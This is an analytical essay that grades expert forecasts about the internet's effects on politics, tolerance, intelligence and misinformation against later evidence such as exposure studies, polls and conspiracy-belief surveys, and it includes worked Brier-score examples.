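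The statement about civic involvement mentioned bowling leagues, a reference to *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American clubs and associations. That decline continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 28.8% of Americans volunteered in 2004 and 25.3% in 2014, while union membership fell from 12.5% to 11.1% of employees. Earlier studies of protest and voting showed that the internet encouraged some kinds of participation, but the prediction was for a substantial overall increase.

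More respondents challenged the statement about social networks than any of the other 13, perhaps because one half of it could be true without the other. People can have many more contacts without trusting strangers more. Networks had grown in one sense by 2014, when half of adult American Facebook users had more than 200 friends on the site. But Robin Dunbar (2016) found that people with unusually large online networks had more acquaintances but no more close friends. In the General Social Survey, about three in ten Americans said in 2014 that most people can be trusted, no more than in 2006.

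The panel did better on extreme groups. In 2014 Islamic State seized Mosul, and the United Nations estimated that 15,000 foreigners from more than 80 countries had gone to fight for it and similar groups in Syria and Iraq. The trend in the United States was less clear. The Southern Poverty Law Center counted 762 hate groups in 2004, 1,018 in 2011 and 784 in 2014. These figures count organisations, not members, and a person can now follow an extreme movement online without joining anything. The forecast was partly right, but how much the internet contributed is disputed.

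The statement about political filtering made three claims. The claim that most people would filter out opposing views failed, since browsing records from 2009 showed that most Americans' online news was fairly mixed. Political debate did become more polarized in the United States, though how much the internet contributed is disputed. The claim about consensus can't be graded without a definition of "difficult". A budget dispute partly closed the American government for 16 days in October 2013, but two months later Congress passed a two-year budget deal with votes from both parties.

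Some respondents treated these claims separately. In comments published in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, Benjamin Compaine, who wrote about media ownership, pointed out that people had always bought newspapers that shared their views, and he doubted that compromise would disappear. Alexandra Samuel, then at Harvard, thought politics would keep coming up among Red Sox fans and Labrador owners who had not chosen one another for their opinions. An anonymous respondent accepted that people would filter information but suspected that meeting opposing views polarized them. Christopher Bail's 2018 Twitter experiment found this effect among Republicans.

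These comments showed more insight than the vote totals, but with so many, a few were bound to look good later. Others look much worse, such as the one from B. Keith Fulton of the telecommunications company Verizon, who expected the level of political discourse to rise as the internet spread.

The panel's most accurate judgment may have been that the internet would greatly change news and publishing. Fox and colleagues asked the panel to rate how much the internet would change each of 11 institutions and activities within ten years, from 1 for no change to 10 for radical change. News and publishing had the highest average, 8.46, and politics and government scored 7.39. The collapse of newspaper employment soon showed that respondents were right to expect so much upheaval in news. But they rated only the size of the change, not whether the public would end up better informed.

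### A worked example of scoring the votes

Calculating Brier scores from the votes means treating them as probabilities, which they are not. For the statement on extreme groups, 48% agreed, 22% disagreed and 11% challenged it, so the share agreeing among those who answered was 48/81, or 0.59. If the statement counts as true, its Brier score is (0.59 − 1)², or 0.17.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Score if false | Score if true |
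|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and polarization | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Extreme groups | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Civic involvement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Larger networks and trust | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Online voting | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

A strict grader would count only the statement on extreme groups as true, which gives an average of about 0.19. A more generous grader might also count the statement on polarization, because debate did become more polarized, and that would raise the average to about 0.23. Both averages are better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

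That small success depends on how the grader counts the respondents who challenged a statement. The table counts them as disagreeing, which is right if they thought the statement was false. If they thought it was too muddled to answer, the grader should leave them out. Leaving them out raises the share agreeing with the statement on larger networks and trust from 45% to 66%, and the average score for all five statements becomes 0.27 on the strict count or 0.28 on the generous one. Both scores are worse than the panel would have earned by giving every statement a 50% chance.

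A vote share also isn't a probability, because a vote shows only whether an expert thinks an event is more likely than not, not how sure they are. If 100 experts each think an event has a 60% chance, the share agreeing that it will happen will be 100%. If 60 experts think the chance is 55% and the other 40 think it is 5%, the share will be 60%, although the average probability is only 35%.

Five statements are also far too few to measure skill. Someone who knew nothing about the internet and gave every statement a 20% chance would have scored 0.16 on the strict count, which is better than the panel, and 0.28 on the generous count, which is worse.

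### Forecasts for 2020

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviews eight forecasts for 2020 from the organisers' own earlier surveys. Its summary dates the question about institutions to 2005–06, but its detailed section and the original report both date it to 2009–10. The original surveys reported separate results for selected experts and for everyone who answered. The review gives the experts' percentages for the questions about intelligence and tolerance, but the percentage for everyone who answered on the question about institutions.

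| Statement for 2020, shortened | Survey dates | Selected experts | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | Dec 2009 – Jan 2010 | 81% of 371 agreed | 76% of 895 agreed |
| People are more tolerant, largely because of the internet | Dec 2007 – Mar 2008 | 56% of 578 disagreed | 55% of 1,196 disagreed |
| Online cooperation has made institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | Dec 2009 – Jan 2010 | 71% of 371 agreed | 72% of 895 agreed |

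The corrections hardly change the results, but they show that a wider group of respondents voted much like the selected experts.

#### Intelligence

The statement on intelligence was a response to Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", which argued that the web was wearing away his ability to read deeply. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Future of the Internet*, made respondents choose between two futures. In one, better access to information had made people smarter and better at making choices, and Carr was wrong. In the other, the internet had not enhanced intelligence and might be lowering the IQs of heavy users, and Carr was right. Carr chose the second, but said that average IQ was not what worried him. He thought people would get better at finding things and worse at contemplation.

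Nobody defined intelligence, so the forecast is unresolved, but there is little sign of the general improvement that most respondents expected. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of nearly 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning and in completing patterns and series, but rose in mentally rotating shapes. Later volunteers may have been a different mix of people or tried less hard, so the declines don't prove that Americans became less intelligent, let alone that the internet was responsible.

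Some respondents again made more careful forecasts in their comments than the options allowed. Alex Halavais of the Association of Internet Researchers expected skill at finding information to replace memory as a mark of intelligence. Andy Oram, an editor at O'Reilly Media, thought search engines would help people who valued deep knowledge, while everyone else could become dilettantes. Oram's forecast resembles Prior's finding that more media choice widened the gap between people who liked news and people who didn't.

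#### Tolerance

The statement on tolerance was easier to test because it listed the expected results of greater tolerance: less violence, less sectarian strife, and fewer overt acts of bigotry and hate crimes. The statement failed by those measures. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 56 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, a record at the time. The FBI recorded 7,783 hate-crime incidents in the United States in 2008 and 8,263 in 2020, although these figures depend heavily on which police forces report.

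Attitudes improved more than behaviour in some countries. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2008 to 67% in 2020. Pew Research Center's 2019 global survey found clear rises in acceptance of homosexuality in other countries, including India, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. The majority were therefore right to reject the statement as a whole, but a respondent who expected only opinions to become more tolerant, and only in some countries, would also have been right.

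Many of the sceptics quoted in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* gave good reasons. Philip Lu of Wells Fargo expected the internet to connect isolated people with extreme views to others like them. Fred Baker, an internet engineer, thought people would understand opposing viewpoints better without becoming more tolerant of them. Clay Shirky forecast that a stronger sense of group membership would fragment large multi-ethnic states, and mentioned the secession movements in Scotland and Belgium. Scotland voted to stay in the United Kingdom in 2014, and both the United Kingdom and Belgium were still intact in 2020.

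#### Institutions

The forecast about institutions was partly right. Governments and companies moved many services online, which saved people time. But greater efficiency doesn't imply greater responsiveness, since an agency can process forms faster while ignoring complaints. Vogels and colleagues noted that by 2019 government responsiveness had risen in most countries, yet most Americans doubted that their elected officials were responsive. American labour productivity grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with a significant improvement in efficiency across the economy.

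The 72% vote for change overstated respondents' confidence. In Anderson and Rainie (2010), *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, many of those who chose change doubted it would arrive by 2020, and most thought businesses would change much faster than governments. Matthew Allen, an internet researcher at Curtin University in Australia, wrote that the date was the main problem. Stephen Downes had expected people to be well on the way to governing and educating themselves without such institutions by 2020. In 2020 he told the organisers he was surprised how slowly this had happened, and he moved his forecast back another ten years. His forecast for 2020 had failed, though the change may still come.

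### What the forecasters thought they had missed

In October 2020 the organisers interviewed Carr and Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had written a 2009 rebuttal to Carr's article. Carr thought research had supported him. He cited experiments by Adrian Ward, a psychologist at the University of Texas, in which having a smartphone nearby reduced people's working memory even when they weren't using it. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda (2022) later repeated one of the experiments and did not find the effect, which weakens that evidence.

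Cascio conceded much more, saying that he and most other futurists had "entirely missed" the internet's impact on emotion. In the 2000s they had looked at blogs and search engines and seen a medium for information. They thought of it as a technology of the mind, but took "mind" to mean only intelligence. Cascio now considered the internet a medium of interaction, in which people demand responses from one another and messages can be designed to provoke those responses. He thought someone arguing on Facebook was far more likely to lose the ability to think than someone who got lost in Wikipedia.

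The same mistake lay behind a fear Cascio recalled, that Google would make everyone think alike by organising the world's information. By 2020 he instead saw people living with conflicting versions of reality. He also admitted that he and others had seen only good in marginalised groups finding one another online, forgetting that some groups are marginalised because they are harmful.

His explanation fits the evidence on polarization, which shows a clearer rise in hostility between parties than in the isolation of their news sources. But some forecasters had considered emotion. In the 2009–10 canvassing, Larry Press of California State University suspected that emotion and personality would change more than intelligence. Cascio himself had warned in 2008 that seeing more of one's enemies often increases hostility. He and others seem to have considered emotion when the organisers asked about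 tolerance but overlooked it when they asked about intelligence.

Vogels and colleagues concluded that many of the forecasts for 2020 were "on the mark", but they chose eight trends from four canvassings and calculated no overall hit rate, so their conclusion is only an impression. In one of their better examples, 57% of respondents in 2011 rejected the idea that English would become so indispensable online that it displaced other languages. David Clark, an MIT researcher who helped build the internet, had expected most people's experience of it to stay local. He explained in 2020 that it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. Negroponte had also expected local cultures to survive, but Clark more accurately concluded that people would mostly use a worldwide network to stay within them.

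### The theses for 2025

The organisers let respondents write their own forecasts for 2025. Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) sorted 1,867 answers into 15 theses, of which eight were hopeful, six were worried and one was advice. This avoided forcing people to choose between two bad options, but without votes, nobody can tell how many respondents supported each thesis. Several theses are also only predictions that something "may" happen.

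One hopeful thesis was that the internet would increase relationships across the planet and reduce ignorance. Tim Bray, a software developer who had worked on web standards, forecast that myth and conspiracy theory would recede to "dark corners" where nice people don't go. He reasoned that Wikipedia had given everyone instant access to basic facts. He was right about Wikipedia, but his forecast failed. Joseph Uscinski and colleagues (2022) found no general rise or decline in conspiracy beliefs over time. Such beliefs did not stay in dark corners either. In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years promoting the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism, became the American health secretary.

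Another thesis predicted more political awareness, more peaceful change and more uprisings like the Arab Spring. Such uprisings did follow, including one in September 2025 in which young Nepalis protesting against corruption and a ban on social media brought down their government within two days. More than 70 people died, however, and nonviolent campaigns had been succeeding less often since 2010. The thesis is partly borne out, but the evidence is much stronger for more protest than for more peaceful change.

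Some respondents expected borders to matter less, as Negroponte had, and expected new "nations" of people with shared interests to escape state control. Others expected governments to assert their power and the internet to break into separate networks. The second group was much more accurate. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024.

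In the same canvassing, reported in Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014), more than 1,400 people answered a yes-or-no question about whether it would become significantly harder to get and share content online by 2025. Sixty-five percent answered no, but some wrote that this was their hope and not necessarily their prediction, so hope may have distorted the vote. The other 35% were right about Russia, where the government has since blocked Facebook, Instagram and many independent news sites. The respondents' written lists of threats were more accurate than the majority's vote, and Pew's summary of them listed government blocking first.

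Some individual forecasts also held up well. John Markoff, a technology reporter at The New York Times, imagined a person hearing their mother's voice on the phone but actually talking to malware. By 2023, criminals were using cloned voices to defraud the relatives of the people they imitated. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, forecast online voting better than the 2004 statement had. He thought it might arrive, but only with very strong ways of checking voters' identities. His forecast was conditional and hedged, so the continued rarity of online voting does not refute it.

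### The turn to pessimism

Respondents became gloomier over these years. In 2014, the organisers described the great majority of people in their first canvassing as mainly optimistic. Shirvell's *15 predictions for the future of the Internet* (2014) reports Janna Anderson saying that most respondents had, for the first time, described as many negatives as positives. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (2017), experts split evenly over whether false and misleading narratives online would decline over the next decade.

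By the time of Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020), pessimists outnumbered optimists. Of the respondents, 49% expected uses of technology to weaken core aspects of democracy by 2030, 33% expected them mostly to strengthen it, and 18% expected no significant change. They answered in July and August 2019, before the pandemic and the attack on the US Capitol.

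The organisers changed both the questions and the respondents between surveys, so the results do not show a steady decline in optimism. Most respondents had already rejected the hopeful statement about tolerance in 2008. Pew Research Center's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy* (2020) reported that 84% of respondents in the 2019 canvassing also expected significant social and civic innovation by 2030. The two results are compatible, since people may invent remedies in response to worsening damage.

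Experts in both 2004 and 2017 may have been extending recent events into the future, so their growing pessimism does not show that they were getting better at forecasting. Respondents in 2004 had just watched blogs and broadband spread, while those in 2017 had just lived through an election full of fabricated news.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 will be hard to resolve unless researchers agree on measures in advance. For misinformation, they could take a measurement from around 2017 of the share of what people saw that was false, and repeat it in 2027 with the same method and a comparable sample. Counting false posts wouldn't work, because the number of posts of every kind keeps growing. Researchers would also have to decide whether false stories that few people believe count as much as those that many believe.

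V-Dem's country scores for 2019 and 2030 can show whether democracy weakened, but the experts were asked how technology would affect it. If democracy declines because elected leaders weaken courts and newspapers for reasons unrelated to the internet, the 49% who expected technology to weaken it will be right about the decline but wrong about the cause. The 33% who expected technology to strengthen democracy could be right even if it declines, provided that it would have declined further without the technology. Testing these forecasts would take natural experiments like those on broadband and 3G, preferably in many countries. The forecast of significant civic innovation is too easy to satisfy, since almost any new civic website would count unless someone defines "significant" first.

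The canvassings have since turned to AI. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports that most respondents wanted leaders to build coordinated protection against AI's effects on people. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) gives the number of responses as 386 and reports that experts worried less about a sudden disaster than about people slowly losing control by relying on AI for decisions. Much of this is advice, which can't be scored for accuracy, and the ten-year outlook can't be fully checked until about 2036.

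### Verdicts

The percentages are the shares of all respondents who agreed with the whole statement, even where the table splits it.

| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| **For 2014** | | |
| Most people filtering out opposing political views (32%) | Failed | Contested |
| More polarized political debate (32%) | Borne out in the United States | Contested |
| Consensus becoming difficult or impossible (32%) | Unresolved, because of its wording | Unsupported |
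| Extreme groups solidifying and growing (48%) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| Substantially more civic involvement (42%) | Failed in the United States | Contested |
| Far larger social networks (39%) | Partly borne out, for acquaintances | Supported |
| More trust in society (39%) | Failed in the United States | Unsupported |
| Most American votes cast online, with higher turnout (32%) | Failed | Unsupported |
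| **For 2020** | | |
| Enhanced human intelligence (76%) | Unresolved, with indirect evidence against it | Unsupported |
| More tolerant attitudes (33%) | Partly borne out | Unsupported |
| Less violence, strife and hate crime (33%) | Failed | Unsupported |
| Significantly more efficient and responsive institutions (72%) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| **For 2025** | | |
| Conspiracy theories receding (Bray) | Failed | Unsupported |
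| More uprisings and peaceful change | Partly borne out | Supported for protest |
| Borders meaning less | Failed | Unsupported |
| Governments asserting control and dividing the internet | Borne out | Not applicable, because governments did it |
| **Not yet due** | | |
| Less false information online by 2027 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Technology weakening democracy by 2030 (49%) | Unresolved | Contested so far |

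## 2013 to 2018: forecasts of a flood of misinformation

Experts canvassed in 2017 split evenly over whether false information online would decline. Other forecasters expected false information to cause panics, outweigh the truth, or stop facts from influencing politics. These forecasts need separate tests, because a rumour can start a riot even if few people see it, and a false story seen by millions may change hardly anyone's mind.

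### What the forecasters expected

Worry about falsehood in new media long predates the internet. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 1925 Harper's Magazine article, "Fake news and the public", which complained that new technologies made it harder to tell rumour from fact. Yet few internet forecasters of the 1990s treated organised falsehood as a central problem. Clifford Stoll complained about unchecked data and K. Eric Drexler expected heaps of garbage, but neither was mainly concerned with deliberate campaigns. The clearest exceptions were John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, who forecast "netwar" in *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993). They expected governments or movements to try to change what a population believed about itself and the world, by methods including propaganda, deceiving local media and promoting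 dissident movements over computer networks.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* (2013) contained a prominent warning about misinformation. The Forum had asked more than 1,000 experts to rate 50 risks over the next ten years, including "massive digital misinformation". A chapter on that risk considered how constant connection could enable "digital wildfires" that did damage offline. It described two dangerous situations. When tension is already high, a false report can do harm before a correction arrives, like a shout of "fire!" in a crowded theatre. Among like-minded people, a false claim that fits their existing views may resist correction altogether, especially in private channels such as text messages. The report said that nearly all of this "could" happen, not that it would, so a decade without digital wildfires would not have refuted it. It also named misguided attempts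 at prevention as the greater danger.

Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, made a much bolder forecast, that by 2022 "most people in mature economies will consume more false information than true ...". The press release gave little reasoning, and most of the explanation was advice to companies about protecting their brands. Fox News' *Fake news is here to stay, study says* reported that the analysts, Magnus Revang and Whit Andrews, expected confirmation bias to drive the trend, because people look for information that fits what they already believe. That could explain why someone prefers a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome fact, but not why people would consume more false information than true, since they can also find plenty of true stories that suit them.

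According to CIO Insight's *Gartner's Strategic Predictions for 2018 & Beyond*, Gartner also expected a tenfold increase by 2018 in commercial projects to detect fake news, and a law against false information in a major country by 2020. A companion forecast concerned fakes made by AI.

Claims that a "post-truth" age had begun multiplied after the American election of November 2016. Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year, defining it as a condition in which facts influence public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. Most of these claims described the present, but some were forecasts. Raconteur's *Lies and chatbots are also undermining commerce* quotes the journalist Matthew d'Ancona warning that anyone who thought the collapse of truth in politics would not affect the rest of society was "in for a shock".

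### How much false news people saw

In an alarming early count, BuzzFeed's Craig Silverman reported in November 2016 that the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook had drawn more shares, reactions and comments in the last months of the campaign than the 20 most popular stories from major news outlets. But comparing only the top 20 leaves out almost everything people read. A major outlet's audience is spread over thousands of stories, while a hoax site may depend on one or two popular ones.

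Three teams then measured what people saw or visited. Grinberg and colleagues linked Twitter accounts to American voter registration records and sampled the posts that reached each account. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) combined a survey with records of the web pages the respondents visited. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) also covered television and mobile phones.

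| Study | People observed | What counted as false | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg and colleagues | 16,442 Twitter accounts, August to December 2016 | Links to 300 sources of fake news | 1.2% of political links for the average user |
| Guess and colleagues | 2,525 adults, October and November 2016 | Articles on untrustworthy sites | 5.9% of the hard-news articles people read |
| Allen and colleagues | National panels of up to about 100,000 people, 2016 to 2018 | Time spent on 98 sites | About 1% of news and 0.15% of all media |

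The shares differ mainly because the researchers divided by different totals. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on all media, about 400 of them unrelated to news, and they watched more than five times as much news on television as they read online. False articles can therefore make up a sizable share of the political pages someone opens but take up very little of their day, about 40 seconds on average by Allen and colleagues' estimate.

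Averages also don't show how unevenly people consumed this material. On Twitter, 1% of the accounts in the sample received 80% of the exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1%, or about 16 accounts, made about 80% of the shares. Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of these prolific accounts were partly automated. The heaviest consumers raised fake sources' share of all political links reaching the sample to 5%, four times the share for the typical user.

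Visits to untrustworthy websites were less concentrated. Guess and colleagues estimated that 44.3% of American adults visited at least one such site during the last weeks of the campaign, but 62% of the visits came from the fifth of people with the most conservative news diets. In the most conservative tenth, these sites supplied about 21% of the news people read. Visitors spent an average of 64 seconds on an untrustworthy article, compared with 42 seconds on a page from a hard-news site.

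Gartner's forecast was about what most people would consume, so the closest test is how many people consumed more fake news than mainstream news. Allen and colleagues found that 1.97% of their desktop panel did. Most of that group read very little news of any kind, and the figure fell to 0.7% when the researchers counted only people who spent at least a minute a day on fake news. Including television would have lowered it further.

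This evidence stops in 2018 and covers only the United States. Allen and colleagues also classified whole websites, so they missed false statements in reputable outlets and false posts without links. These gaps matter, but they would have to be enormous for the forecast to have been right. Even if the researchers had missed nine-tenths of the false news, it would have made up only about a tenth of the news Americans consumed.

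Gartner said that false content went well beyond news. If "false information" includes every advertisement, retouched photograph and television drama, most people may have passed the forecast's threshold long before 2017, in which case it predicted nothing new.

Exposure to untrustworthy sites then appears to have fallen. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the 2016 method with 1,151 American adults. It found that 26.2% visited an untrustworthy site, down from 44.3% in 2016, even though its list of such sites was more than three times as long and it also tracked phones. Those who visited such sites did so less often and stayed for less time. The fall was mainly among people with liberal news diets, and the most conservative tenth showed no significant change.

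The share of visits to untrustworthy sites that came just after a visit to Facebook also fell, from 15.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2020. Facebook had begun labelling and demoting misinformation after the 2016 election, so the warnings may have helped to reduce the problem. False claims may also have moved into videos, podcasts and private messages, which can't be tracked with a list of websites.

For a 2025 study, Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organisation, and its partners sampled posts instead of websites. They found the posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain by searching for terms related to disputed subjects such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. They judged about 20% of the sampled TikTok posts false or misleading, compared with 8% on YouTube and 2% on LinkedIn. The percentages aren't comparable with the 1% for American news, because the researchers searched where they expected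 falsehoods. But the figures do suggest that someone who looks for information about vaccines on TikTok will meet many more falsehoods than the average news reader does.

### What people believed

If falsehoods had been taking over, more people should have come to believe them. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) compared polls on 46 conspiracy theories in the United States, some spanning half a century, and on six theories in six European countries. They also tracked Americans' general tendency toward conspiracy thinking from 2012 to 2021. None of the comparisons showed a systematic increase. Belief in the most famous theory declined as the internet spread. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed more than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy fell from 81% in 2001 to 65% in 2023.

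Average belief can stay stable while worrying changes occur. Believers may have become more committed or better organised, and old theories can lose believers while new ones, which have no earlier polls for comparison, gain them. In Monmouth University polls, about three in ten Americans said in both 2020 and 2023 that Joe Biden had won the presidency only through fraud. That belief took hold within weeks of the election and did not grow afterwards.

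Untrustworthy sites are unlikely to explain why so many people believed the claims of election fraud. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that one-sided online news diets were rare around the 2020 and 2022 elections, and argued that journalists' doubts about the fraud claims often failed to reach the public. Donald Trump and his allies were making those claims on television and at rallies, so people could hear them without visiting an untrustworthy site.

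Researchers have found only small effects from the false content itself. In *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (2020), Guess, Lockett and colleagues found that people who saw such content became more likely to believe its claims, but their wider political attitudes changed little. R. Kelly Garrett followed the same Americans through each of two campaigns for *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (2019). Using social media for politics slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, but had no overall effect on false beliefs about the main issues in 2016.

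Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016 had been a large part of the alarm. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), by Gregory Eady and colleagues, linked survey answers to what respondents' feeds contained. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and most heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. However, studies of this kind are not precise enough to exclude every effect that could matter in a close election. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler warned that their own data could rule out only very large effects on voting.

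The post-truth claim also implies that facts no longer changed minds. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) showed more than 10,000 Americans corrections of politicians' statements on 52 issues, and people's beliefs generally became more accurate, even when the correction embarrassed their own side. But Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that when they corrected claims Trump had made, his supporters accepted the correction and supported him just as much. Facts still affected beliefs but often did not affect votes. We don't know whether facts affected votes more before 2016, because nobody ran the same experiments in earlier decades.

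### Misleading without being false

All the exposure studies above count material from sources that researchers had classed as unreliable. Rabb (2023), in *What is the disinformation problem?*, objects that true statements can also mislead. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jason Stanley, in which someone says "Muslims are among us", which is literally true, in a tone meant to frighten people. Rabb also argues that the usual focus on social media and foreign agents takes attention away from domestic politicians, parties and news companies.

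The best evidence for the first of these objections concerns vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how particular headlines changed the intention to get vaccinated. They then used those results to predict the effect of every other link, and multiplied each effect by the number of people who had seen the link:

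total effect = effect per view × number of views

Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged sceptical content, but they had only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. Accurate but discouraging stories had far more views. One Chicago Tribune headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached nearly 55 million people, although nobody had shown that the vaccine killed him. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that flagged falsehoods lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and that unflagged sceptical content lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

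The size of these effects is uncertain, since the survey measured intentions rather than vaccinations and most of the estimates came from a model. The ratio is so large that the main result would hold even if the estimates were considerably off. That result supports both sides of the dispute, because outright falsehood was rare and did little damage overall, as the exposure studies would suggest, but those studies had left out the more influential material. Jennifer Allen also led the 2020 study that found so little fake news, and its discussion section had already suggested that ordinary news was a more likely source of the public's mistaken beliefs.

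### Rumours, small groups and other countries

The World Economic Forum's warning has fared better than Gartner's, and it does not depend on averages. Some of its examples were recent events. In 2012, 30,000 people from Assam fled Bangalore after text messages warned them of attacks. *Stamping out digital wildfires* (Siddiqi, 2013) describes attacks on centuries-old Buddhist temples in Bangladesh, also in 2012, after an offensive image appeared on a local Buddhist's Facebook profile.

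In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion in value before recovering within minutes. In India, mobs killed more than 20 people in 2018 after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. The market fall is easy to attribute to the false report because it began and ended with it. The killings are harder to attribute to WhatsApp, since similar rumours had led to lynchings before smartphones, and nobody can know what would have happened in the same villages without it.

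Low average exposure to fake news does not rule out riots or attacks, which need only a few participants. Among desktop users, 0.7% read mostly fake news, and at least a minute of it a day. The same share of American adults would be nearly two million people. A small group can also reach many others. Sahar Baribi-Bartov, Briony Swire-Thompson and Nir Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 registered voters on Twitter during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them shared 80% of the fake news. About one in twenty of the voters followed at least one of these people.

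Almost all the measurements of exposure come from the United States, and the few from elsewhere are less reassuring. *The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook* (2019) found that Dutch users interacted more with clickbait pages than with mainstream news between 2013 and 2017. Much clickbait is silly rather than false, though, and interactions, meaning clicks or comments, are a poor measure of how many people saw a post. Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles (2020) judged about 13% of a sample of images from Indian political groups on WhatsApp to be misinformation. Political groups are not typical of WhatsApp, but the figure is far higher than any in the American studies.

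Tiago Ventura and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such messages in Brazil by getting people to cut back on WhatsApp media before the 2022 election. Participants remembered seeing fewer of the campaign's false rumours, but they did not become detectably better at telling true rumours from false ones, or detectably less polarized. Low exposure may therefore not be the only reason American studies find small effects, although the experiment's few weeks were a short time to undo beliefs formed over years.

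Organised campaigns became more common. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) reports a count of countries with disinformation campaigns, which rose from 28 in 2017 to 70 in 2019. Part of the rise may be due to researchers searching more closely. Arquilla and Ronfeldt were right that governments would adopt these methods, but the number of campaigns does not measure whether they work.

### The argument over harm

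The dispute became public in June 2024, when Budak, Nyhan and colleagues published *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* in Nature. They argued that journalists and public intellectuals often wrongly assume that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization. David Rothschild, one of the team, told Undark that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare" (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024). The team still wanted platforms held accountable for the fringe that consumes most misinformation, and thought the harms might be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is less research.

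Scientific American contrasted this with another Nature commentary, in which Ullrich Ecker and colleagues called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people might think. Berger (2024), who studies extremism, replied that Budak and colleagues had refuted three very specific claims. His point is fair, because someone can reject all three and still worry about election lies told by a president. But those claims were common, and Gartner's forecast was a more extreme version of the first.

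*Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) adds that researchers are losing the means to settle the matter. Platforms have stopped sharing data, particularly about poorer countries, and some American research centres closed after lawsuits. The commentary also gives evidence for the Forum's fear of misguided remedies, reporting that governments have used laws against misinformation to arrest or imprison more than 120 journalists since 2016.

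Budak and colleagues have the stronger case on how much false news a typical American sees. Their argument about wider social harm is less well supported because it relies partly on short trials on individual users, which can miss effects that spread through a whole society.

### Why alarm may outrun the evidence

One reason is that people cite large numbers without a total to compare them with. Economists who collected 156 false stories from the 2016 campaign counted about 38 million shares, a figure that looks much smaller beside everything else Facebook's users shared. Researchers also studied what was easiest to study. Allen and colleagues counted 2,210 English-language publications with "fake news" in the title between January 2017 and their final submission, and only 329 with "television news" or "TV news", although people got most of their news from television.

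Forecasts can also come to sound more certain as people repeat them. Fox News called Gartner's prediction the finding of a "study". Raconteur attributed it to "research" and changed "false information" to "fake news", which made the claim narrower and even less plausible. The World Economic Forum's chapter opened with a similar case, the panic that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* supposedly caused in 1938. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow (2013) argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. In a telephone survey of 5,000 households that night, only 2% said they were listening to the play.

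People also tend to think that others are more gullible than they are, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Some of them are right, but more than half of people can't be less gullible than the median person. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi (2023) surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were than themselves, particularly strangers. Those who worried more were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation. The surveys can't show that the belief causes the worry.

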